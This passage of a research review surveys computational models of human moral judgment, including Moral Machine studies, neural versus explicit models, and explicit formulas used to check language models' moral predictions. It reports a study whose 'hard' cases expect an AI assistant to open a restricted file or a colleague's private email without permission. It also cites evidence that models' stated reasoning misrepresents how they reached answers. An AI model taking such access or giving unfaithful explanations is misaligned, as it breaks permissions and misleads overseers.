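Most of the evidence on priors for moral judgment comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. It collected about 40 million decisions in total, but a typical session had only 13 dilemmas, so it provides very little data about any one person.

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, tried to infer individuals' weights from these short sessions. They described the experiment's characters and circumstances using 18 features, such as being young, pregnant, a doctor or a passenger. A person's weights give each outcome a value, and the difference between the two values determines how likely the person is to choose to swerve.

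Eight choices between two options are too few to determine 18 weights, so Kim and colleagues used a hierarchical model, in which each person's weights come from a normal distribution for that person's group. The model uses everyone's choices to estimate the group's average weights, how much they vary between people, and how they vary together. If people who value babies highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, someone's choice about a baby shifts the estimates of both weights for that person.

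The researchers gave the model eight judgments from each person and had it predict the other five. Its accuracy rose as they increased the number of people from 4 to 128. A version that modeled each person separately did not improve, because it could not learn about one person from another's choices.

Theory determined the features in this prior and the rule for adding them up, but the group's typical weights came from the data. The model's success therefore supports borrowing information from other people more than it supports any theory about what they value.

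Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, tested how much the details of the prior matter. She used a German experiment in which 201 people faced driving dilemmas in virtual reality. Kim and colleagues' approach predicted 82% of choices. Accuracy improved when Sivill changed the prior to allow for larger differences between people, which suggests that the original prior was too narrow.

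The highest accuracy, 85.5%, came from a prior that used participants' own principles. Participants rated statements such as "Protecting oneself should have priority over protecting others", and Sivill centered each person's prior halfway between these ratings and the group's average. But participants gave these ratings after the driving test, so some may have adjusted their principles to fit what they had just done. The accuracy also varied a lot depending on which data she held out.

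Sivill then applied the method to 20 more varied dilemmas, on subjects from coma patients to bear attacks. The features from the driving dilemmas were useless there, so she had to design new ones. A prior over weights can't help in a new domain until someone has chosen the features to be weighted. Accuracy rose as she added features, up to seven, and then fell. With eleven, the procedure failed to reach a stable answer.

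### What the formulas had missed

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019; published in PNAS in 2020) compared explicit models with a neural network on 15.2 million Moral Machine judgments. Each judgment was about a dilemma in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

Their explicit models assign a value v to each side:

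v = Σ uᵢ × nᵢ + Σ λₘ × fₘ

The first sum multiplies the number of characters of each type, n, by the value u of saving one. The second adds or subtracts λ for each moral principle that applies to the side (f is 1 if it applies and 0 if not). The researchers started with two principles, a penalty if saving the side requires the car to swerve and a penalty if the pedestrians are crossing illegally. The predicted share of people who save the left side is then

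p = e^v(left) / (e^v(left) + e^v(right))

The neural network received the same information, encoded as 42 numbers, but had to learn how to combine them. It has more than 3,000 parameters, compared with 22 for the explicit model that uses both sums. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted individual choices in dilemmas held out from training.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two principles only | 63.0% |
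| Values of characters only | 71.9% |
| Both | 75.6% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

Even a predictor that knew the majority's choice in every dilemma would have been right only 80.4% of the time, because people disagree.

The explicit models did well on small samples, where the network did poorly, and the network outperformed them only with a great deal of data. In an earlier analysis, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), the same researchers found that the network began to outperform the explicit models at around 100,000 judgments. The first study of Hank's case collected only 3,600. For most moral questions that psychologists study, a network without a prior would have far too little data to learn from.

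Agrawal and colleagues then used the network to improve the explicit model. In a big dataset, many of a model's largest errors come from faulty or unusual data, so they are an unreliable guide to the model's faults. In the dilemma with the largest error, 99.4% of 649 people had apparently chosen to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats. The explicit model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of people chose to kill the humans, so the data for this one were probably wrong.

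The researchers therefore looked for dilemmas where the explicit model's predictions differed from the network's. In one, from the earlier analysis, a car is heading toward a pregnant woman crossing illegally and can swerve into a cat crossing legally. About 78% of people saved the woman. The network predicted 80%, but the explicit model predicted 41% because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference in value between the woman and the cat. People evidently put humans before animals regardless of who is crossing legally, so the researchers added that as a principle.

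Agrawal and colleagues repeated the process. The new principle needed an exception for criminals, whom people were less inclined to save. Children crossing illegally were another problem. People judged them more leniently when they were alone than when an adult was crossing with them, a pattern that a simple sum of values can't produce. After four rounds of changes, the explicit model, in which every weight had a name, matched the network's accuracy of 76.8%.

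The researchers also checked the new principles in experiments with new participants, which makes it less likely that the principles only reflected noise in the original data. Participants chose to save criminals over dogs 11 to 28% less often than they saved other people over dogs. For children crossing illegally, three of the four differences the researchers had predicted were statistically significant.

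Agrawal and colleagues used the network to correct the explicit model, which is the reverse of using an explicit model as a prior. But they also gave the network six contrasts as extra inputs, such as humans versus animals and old versus young, and this prior knowledge improved its performance on small samples while making little difference on large ones. The network could construct the contrasts itself only when it had enough data.

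In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) put similar assumptions into the design of a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with only 104,000 parameters. Each unit of its input represents a type of character, how many there are and which side they are on. They run every dilemma through the network in both orders and average the results, so that swapping the two sides reverses the prediction.

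The transformer correctly predicted human judgments in 77% of held-out Moral Machine scenarios. Goel and colleagues didn't test an explicit model on the same data, and their subset differed from the one Agrawal and colleagues used, so it's unclear whether the extra parameters improved the predictions.

All these tests held out dilemmas that recombine familiar characters. They show that the models can handle new combinations of features, but they don't test how well the models would handle a new rule.

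### Pretraining on a theory's answers

The best-developed example of pretraining is *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019), which started from BEAST, an explicit model of how people choose between two gambles. BEAST combines each gamble's average payoff with tendencies such as assuming the worst outcome or avoiding immediate regret. The researchers trained a network on BEAST's predictions for tens of thousands of invented problems, then fine-tuned it on human choices from two prediction competitions.

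The first competition had only 90 problems, 30 of them reserved for testing. A network trained on the human data alone predicted the observed shares with a root-mean-square error of about 27 percentage points, compared with 10 for BEAST and 7 for the pretrained network. Pretraining therefore made the network more accurate than BEAST, the theory it had learned from, though the test set was small.

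Bourgin and colleagues also collected almost 243,000 human choices on about 13,000 problems. With 1% of the training data, the pretrained network's error was about 13 points, compared with 20 for one trained from scratch. With all the data, the two did equally well. As in the pool example, the prior mattered less as observations accumulated.

Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, applied the same method to four tasks in which people learn concepts from examples. In one, people see a few numbers that a computer program has produced and judge which others it might produce. Given 66 and 78, the Bayesian model strongly favored multiples of 6, whereas people mostly thought of even numbers.

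The researchers pretrained a network on 100,000 episodes generated by the Bayesian model and fine-tuned it on people's answers to 178 sets of numbers. On held-out sets, its predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.81, compared with 0.66 for the Bayesian model and 0.54 for a network without pretraining. Combining pretraining with fine-tuning also gave the best predictions in the other three tasks.

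Nobody appears to have published the equivalent for moral judgment. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020) came close in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*. They trained a network on choices simulated with Kim and colleagues' formula, but the people they tested it on were simulated too, and they never fine-tuned it on real people's choices.

Two recent studies each used part of this approach with language models. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), language models learned from a Bayesian teacher's behavior in invented episodes, but the tasks were recommending films and decoding circuits. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a language model to name the relevant moral foundation, such as care or fairness, before answering improved its predictions of moral judgments, although no explicit model had generated those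 judgments.

The missing experiment would require fairly few resources. Researchers could use the bargaining formula to calculate acceptance shares for thousands of combinations of offer and damage, and a language model to turn each combination into a story. They would then train a second language model on the stories and shares, fine-tune it on a few hundred human judgments, and test it on a rule that neither training stage had covered.

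It is hard to guess how much this would help, because nearly all the evidence comes from dilemmas coded as numbers and from networks far smaller than language models. Those networks had learned nothing about morality before training. An explicit prior might add less to a language model, which has already learned a good deal about morality, as Delphi's results with very little training data suggested. The prior might still correct particular faults, such as giving too much weight to the letter of a rule.

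### When the prior is wrong

The main objection to an explicit prior is that it does the most harm in novel cases. Many human judgments will correct a mistaken assumption, but when there are none, the assumption determines the prediction. In the pool example, if the true weight was 3, the researcher who held firmly to a weight of 8 would overestimate the effect of need by almost 3 points per step. Her prediction for someone in desperate need, four steps above normal, would be off by 11 points.

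More data can't fix a prior that has the wrong form. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people who judge by a sequence of yes-or-no tests. For instance, someone deciding which patient gets a kidney might consider the number of dependents only if both patients would gain many years of life. The study used a learner that modeled these judgments by adding up weighted features. It could at best approximate the sequence of tests with a weighted sum, and its error remained fairly high.

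A flawed prior can still be better than none. In some of Wiedeman and colleagues' simulations, people's weights followed a lopsided distribution, whereas the Bayesian model assumed a normal one. In these simulations, a network trained on 2,000 simulated people predicted better than the Bayesian model. But the Bayesian model always beat a method that assumed nothing about the distribution and used only each person's few answers. This comparison somewhat favors the prior, because the researchers gave the model the correct average and spread.

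Another weakness of pretraining is that a network can learn an explicit model's answers without learning its rule. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors..."* (Tarshish et al., 2026) examines a network that was supposed to have absorbed a Bayesian prior from practice on artificial languages. In one language, every string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 a's, the network predicted the end of the string correctly only for strings with up to 38 a's. A Bayesian learner that had found the rule would be right at any length. The network's errors on new strings also tended to grow with further training, which the prior did not prevent.

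The method differed from the one that Bourgin and Lake used, but the same thing could happen with moral judgments. A network pretrained on lakes that can withstand up to twenty hooks might fail on a lake that can withstand five hundred, while the universalization formula would handle both. Lake and colleagues found more encouraging evidence in another of their tasks, in which people learn logical rules. Fine-tuning on human answers also improved predictions for 11 rules absent from the fine-tuning data.

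Defenders of explicit priors can reply that every learner has a prior, and that an explicit one can at least be inspected. Agrawal and colleagues could see which two penalties had outweighed a woman's life and add a principle to fix the problem. In Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), *From Weights to Words*, ordinary participants made the corrections. As 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas, a program described in plain language the values it had inferred, such as caring about privacy, and participants edited these descriptions. Using their edits as the center of a prior on the weights improved predictions of their other choices.

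This is a good reply, but less reassuring for entirely new cases. Agrawal and colleagues found the faulty penalties using millions of judgments about the same kind of dilemma, and Wojtowicz and colleagues could ask the people whose choices they wanted to predict. Without such data, someone has to notice the error by reading the formula. For example, a reader might notice that a formula based on repair costs leaves out the insult of dog dirt on the front steps.

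Some forms of prior are also easier to correct than others. A researcher can see a weight or a penalty and change it directly. Pretraining, however, spreads the explicit model's assumptions across the network's parameters, so correcting a mistake requires fixing the formula, generating new judgments and training the network again.

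## Explicit models as a check on a language model's moral judgments

An explicit model can also run separately from the language model, as a check on its predictions. Both models predict the acceptance share for the same case. If the predictions differ by more than a set amount, say 20 percentage points, the case goes to a person. Otherwise the language model's prediction stands.

In the earlier example of a lake that can withstand ten hooks, eight people were interested in using one, and the universalization formula gave John's action a share of 73%. If a language model predicted 60%, nobody would review the case, but a prediction of 40% would require a review because the gap is 33 points. The reviewer can see from the formula that eight hooks would do no harm, so the next step is to find out whether the language model failed to account for this. If the answer is still unclear, the reviewer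 can put the case to a few dozen people.

A lower threshold catches smaller errors but creates more work. Setting it below the explicit model's typical error makes little sense, because many of the alarms would then come from that model's errors rather than the language model's.

### An example with 1,000 cases

Suppose a language model predicts judgments of 1,000 new cases, and an explicit model applies to 400 of them. Each prediction is either about right or badly wrong. The language model is badly wrong on 15% of the cases and the explicit model on 20%. The predictions differ by more than the threshold when exactly one is badly wrong. When both are badly wrong, they err in the same direction and agree.

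If the two models' errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 15% × 20% = 3% of the 400 cases, which is 12. The last column of the table shows what happens if they are wrong together on 40 cases instead. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Among the 400 cases with an explicit model | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Language model badly wrong | 60 | 60 |
| Explicit model badly wrong | 80 | 80 |
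| Both badly wrong | 12 | 40 |
| Cases sent to a person | 116 | 60 |
| Language model's errors found | 48 (80%) | 20 (33%) |
| Error rate in the cases not sent | 4% | 12% |

Each model is equally accurate in both columns, but the check finds less than half as many errors when the models share their mistakes. Agreement between them is also weaker evidence that a prediction is right. Without the check, 15% of the language model's predictions would be wrong, and with shared errors the predictions that pass are hardly better. The check still beats choosing cases at random, since the 60 cases it flags contain 20 errors and a random 60 of the 400 would contain about 9.

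The other 600 cases go unchecked. If the language model's error rate is the same in those cases, they contain another 90 errors, so the check finds at most 32% of all the language model's errors, and 13% if the two models share errors.

### When the language model supplies the features

The explicit model and the language model are most likely to share errors when the language model also supplies the explicit model's inputs. If the language model misses a word like "rightfully" in the case about the prisoners, both predictions will be wrong. Comparing the predictions can then show that the language model weighs the features badly, but not that it has misread the case.

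Such misreadings may be common in realistic cases. Kilov and colleagues had 590 people compare answers that language models and members of the public gave to 12 published vignettes. The assessors thought four of the six models identified the morally important features better than the public did. The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios that buried these features among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people. Published vignettes already isolate what matters, so a check that performs well on them may fail on a long email thread or a medical file.

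Having a person supply the features would avoid the problem, but rating four or five quantities takes longer than judging the case. Existing records sometimes contain the features, as when a hospital stores each patient's waiting time and symptom severity. A second language model would be of limited help, because on the reworded scenarios described earlier, the models' ratings resembled one another more than they resembled people's.

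*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar difficulty, which it calls a bootstrapping problem, in using language models to judge whether other models identify morally relevant features. It addresses this by testing whether a model identifies the same features after changes that should make no moral difference. The test would catch a model that identifies the delay to other customers in a deli but not in a bakery, though it would not catch one that misses the delay in every setting.

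Nobody appears to have measured how much the errors of explicit models and language models overlap. On MoralExceptQA, GPT-4 and the hybrids that used its feature values both had about 84% accuracy, but they may have failed on the same vignettes or on different ones. Anyone with the predictions for each vignette could easily check.

### Why not ask the model how sure it is?

Sending a case to a person whenever the language model reports low confidence would take much less work. Dillion and colleagues tested this approach on their 144 moral scenarios by asking three models to rate, from 1 to 7, their confidence in their own moral ratings. The table shows how each model's confidence correlated with its error and with the spread of people's ratings.

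| Model | Confidence and the model's error | Confidence and people's disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.21 | −0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.20 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5 | −0.02 | −0.44 |

A useful confidence rating would have a strong negative correlation with error. GPT-5's ratings had almost no such correlation, and GPT-4o-mini was more confident when its judgments were further from people's average. But all three models were less confident about scenarios that people disagreed about.

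That is of some use, because language models do poorly on these cases. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models matched people's judgments on real dilemmas where most people agreed, but did not capture the range of opinion well where they didn't. Dillion and colleagues had GPT-5 estimate what proportion of people would choose each rating. Its estimates tended to be more accurate when it was more confident, with correlations between confidence and error of −0.33 to −0.40, depending on the measure of error. GPT-3.5's confidence was misleading on the same task. A model's confidence may therefore become a reasonable guide to how well it predicts the share of people who find an act acceptable, but GPT-5 is more than a year old and someone would have to repeat the test with current models.

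### Thinking longer

A language model could also check its own first answer by reasoning for longer. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 scenarios with extended reasoning switched off or set to the minimum, and again with it switched on. Each model answered each scenario three times in each mode and named the ethical theory behind its answer. The table shows how often the majority answer changed between modes.

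| Model | Verdict changed | Named theory changed | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

A second look that changes 1% of verdicts can correct at most 1% of them, so a model that was wrong about 15% of cases would still be wrong about at least 14%. Claude's low figure may just reflect how little it reasoned, since 33 tokens is only a sentence or two. Madur collected no human judgments, so we also don't know whether the changes brought the models' verdicts closer to people's.

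Without extended reasoning, the five models had disagreed on 21 scenarios. With it, the average number of agreeing pairs on those scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Madur treats this rise as suggestive because it would not remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. Some of these scenarios would probably have moved toward agreement on any second run, because Madur selected them for the models' initial disagreement. Agreement across all 100 scenarios barely changed.

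### Reading the model's reasons

A reviewer could instead look for mistakes in the language model's explanation, but this works only if the explanation reflects how the model reached its verdict. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and a case of stolen food. Other language models then sorted the answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment through following social rules to applying universal principles.

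The judges placed 86% of the answers in the two highest stages, 5 and 6, which account for roughly 20% of human adults. Stage 4, where people appeal to law and social order, accounts for about half of adults but only 10% of the models' answers. The models' reasons were usually consistent with their choices. But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, tended to defend choices typical of stages 3 and 4 with arguments from stages 5 and 6. Kasat and colleagues suggest that models have learned in training to use the language of mature moral reasoning but not to reason that way.

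The results show that a model's reasons are a poor guide to how ordinary people would argue. The results are weaker evidence about how the model reached its verdict. Kohlberg's stages classify arguments, and someone at any stage can argue for or against stealing food, so it is doubtful that a choice has a stage. No people checked the judges' classifications, which may have been biased by the arguments' lofty language. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that proving their explanation would require looking inside the models.

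They also cite earlier experiments, not specifically about morality, in which models' written reasoning misrepresented what had determined the answer. This is more direct evidence against relying on explanations. Explanations can also be incomplete. In Zhu and Lazar's study, three leading models covered only 68 to 72% of the philosophers' considerations in their ordinary answers, much less than they covered in their scoring guides. A reviewer therefore can't conclude that a model was unaware of a consideration because its explanation omits it.

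### Following rules or simulating a bargain

A language model can also carry out a theory's procedure in words. Levine and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in their 2025 experiment, which used 240 cases about AI assistants. In one case, a research assistant needs a figure from a restricted file for a $1 million grant proposal. The file's owner can't be reached, but a mistake in the folder's permissions would let the assistant open the file.

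This is one of 120 "hard" cases, in which breaking the rule does little harm and benefits everyone. In the 120 "easy" cases, the harm is large and the benefit small. In the easy version of this one, the file contains confidential genetic data, and opening it would save about 15 minutes of work on a footnote. The expected answer was "yes" in every hard case and "no" in every easy one.

The models answered under four prompts. One asked only for a yes or no. Another told the model to apply the most obvious rules, and a third told it to simulate a negotiation among everyone affected. The last told it to choose between these two methods based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake.

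| Prompt | Accuracy, easy cases | Accuracy, hard cases | Tokens in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no only | Nearly perfect | Noticeably lower | Very few |
| Follow rules | Nearly perfect | Low | Few |
| Choose a procedure | Nearly perfect | Between rules and bargaining | Between rules and bargaining |
| Simulate a bargain | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Most |

The smallest model, o4-mini, benefited most from being able to choose between the two procedures. The models used the procedure that takes more computation more often on the hard cases than on the easy ones, as resource-rational contractualism recommends.

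Because Levine and colleagues chose the expected answers themselves, accuracy here means reaching the contractualist answer, not predicting people's judgments. The prompts also made some of the results almost inevitable. Under the rule prompt, the models were not allowed to consider overall welfare, which was the reason for saying "yes" in the hard cases. Under the bargaining prompt, they had to treat whatever the bargainers agreed to as the moral answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash also helped write the cases it was tested on.

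The experiment does suggest another kind of check, which is to prompt a model in several ways and refer the case to a person if its answers differ. In one hard case, an AI assistant could save a project by retrieving a work email from the private archive of an absent colleague, Chloe. DeepSeek R1 answered "no" when asked directly or told to follow rules, and "yes" when told to bargain. This check needs no formula, so it would work on any case that a model can read. But both answers depend on the same model's reading of the story, and the "yes" also depends on its guess that Chloe would consent. A reviewer should check that guess by asking people how they would feel in her place.

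### Too few explicit models, or too many

The case of Chloe's email also shows how hard it is to choose the right explicit model. Bargaining with Chloe alone may well lead to a "yes". Universalization means considering what would happen if every AI assistant searched private archives whenever it expected consent, which could easily lead to a "no". The prompt that let the models choose a procedure included an instruction to assume, when bargaining, that their answer would not necessarily set a precedent, which largely removes this consideration. Levine and colleagues recognize that choosing the procedure is a separate problem, and there is not yet a method for choosing the one that will best predict people's judgments of a new case.

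One reply is to run every explicit model that might apply and call in a person if any of them disagrees with the language model. This would take up a lot of people's time. In the example with unrelated errors, one explicit model found 48 of the language model's 60 errors and raised 68 false alarms. Three equally accurate models with unrelated errors would find nearly all 60, but they would raise about 166 false alarms in 400 cases.

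Most moral cases have no explicit model against which to check a language model's judgment. The cases that do, such as waiting in line or damaging a neighbor's property, are also the ones with the most human data. The check is therefore least available for new kinds of cases, where it is most needed. Defenders of the check can reply that many organizations face one kind of decision thousands of times. A hospital that uses a language model to help decide who is seen first could develop and test a formula for that decision alone.

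Explicit models can also help before a language model is used. In 2026, Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing moral competence, as described by the university news site UAB Reporter (2026). They distinguish moral performance (giving appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them because of morally relevant considerations). Existing tests can't separate the two, partly because a model may be reasoning about a case or reproducing patterns from its training data, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes as the facsimile problem.

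Haas and colleagues therefore recommend writing new questions in many versions, with some changes that matter morally and others that don't. For example, protecting a surprise party makes lying to a spouse more acceptable, but the day of the week makes no difference. An explicit model also predicts how much each relevant change should move the acceptance share. Researchers who write the cases know the features in advance, so no language model has to supply them, which removes the problem of shared misreadings. The results would apply only to the kinds of cases tested, but they could show which of a language model's judgments need checking later.

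### Whose judgments, and whether they are right

Most of the human data behind the explicit models come from Americans. Language models also tend to predict American opinion better than opinion in some other countries, though less consistently. In Dillion and colleagues' comparison with the 32-country survey on family and gender roles, GPT-4.1's mean squared error was between 0.25 and 0.31 in its five best countries, including the United States, and between 0.59 and 0.84 in its five worst, including France and Japan. Llama 3.3 70B also did well in the United States and badly in France and Japan, but it did best in India. If both the formula and the language model lean toward American opinion, they will agree about a case in Japan and both be wrong.

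An explicit model is fairly easy to adapt to another culture, since a few hundred local answers may be enough to refit its few parameters. Refitting won't help if people there consider something the formula leaves out, such as the age of the person who wants to go first. Haas and colleagues suggest that testing may eventually require a global effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures. Checking a language model by looking for disagreements with an explicit model would need the same local data.

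A deeper objection is that people's judgments may be wrong. If 80% of people would accept an unjust action and both models predict 80%, the check won't flag the case. One could instead compare the predicted share with the answer ideal bargainers would reach. A large gap would indicate that popular opinion and contractualism conflict. For example, when Hank is offered $1 million to paint his neighbor's house, many people say he should refuse, although both men could end up richer. The gap doesn't show who is mistaken, and someone who rejects contractualism has no reason to side with the bargainers.

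*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring competence by structural conditions rather than against a human baseline. Such a test could reveal that a model's judgments are inconsistent with one another, but even fully consistent judgments can be wrong.

The person who reviews a case therefore needs to know whether the aim is to predict what people will accept or to decide what the hospital or the AI assistant ought to do. The reviewer should ask more people to make the prediction, but has to weigh the reasons to make the decision, and may justifiably reach a conclusion that most people would reject.
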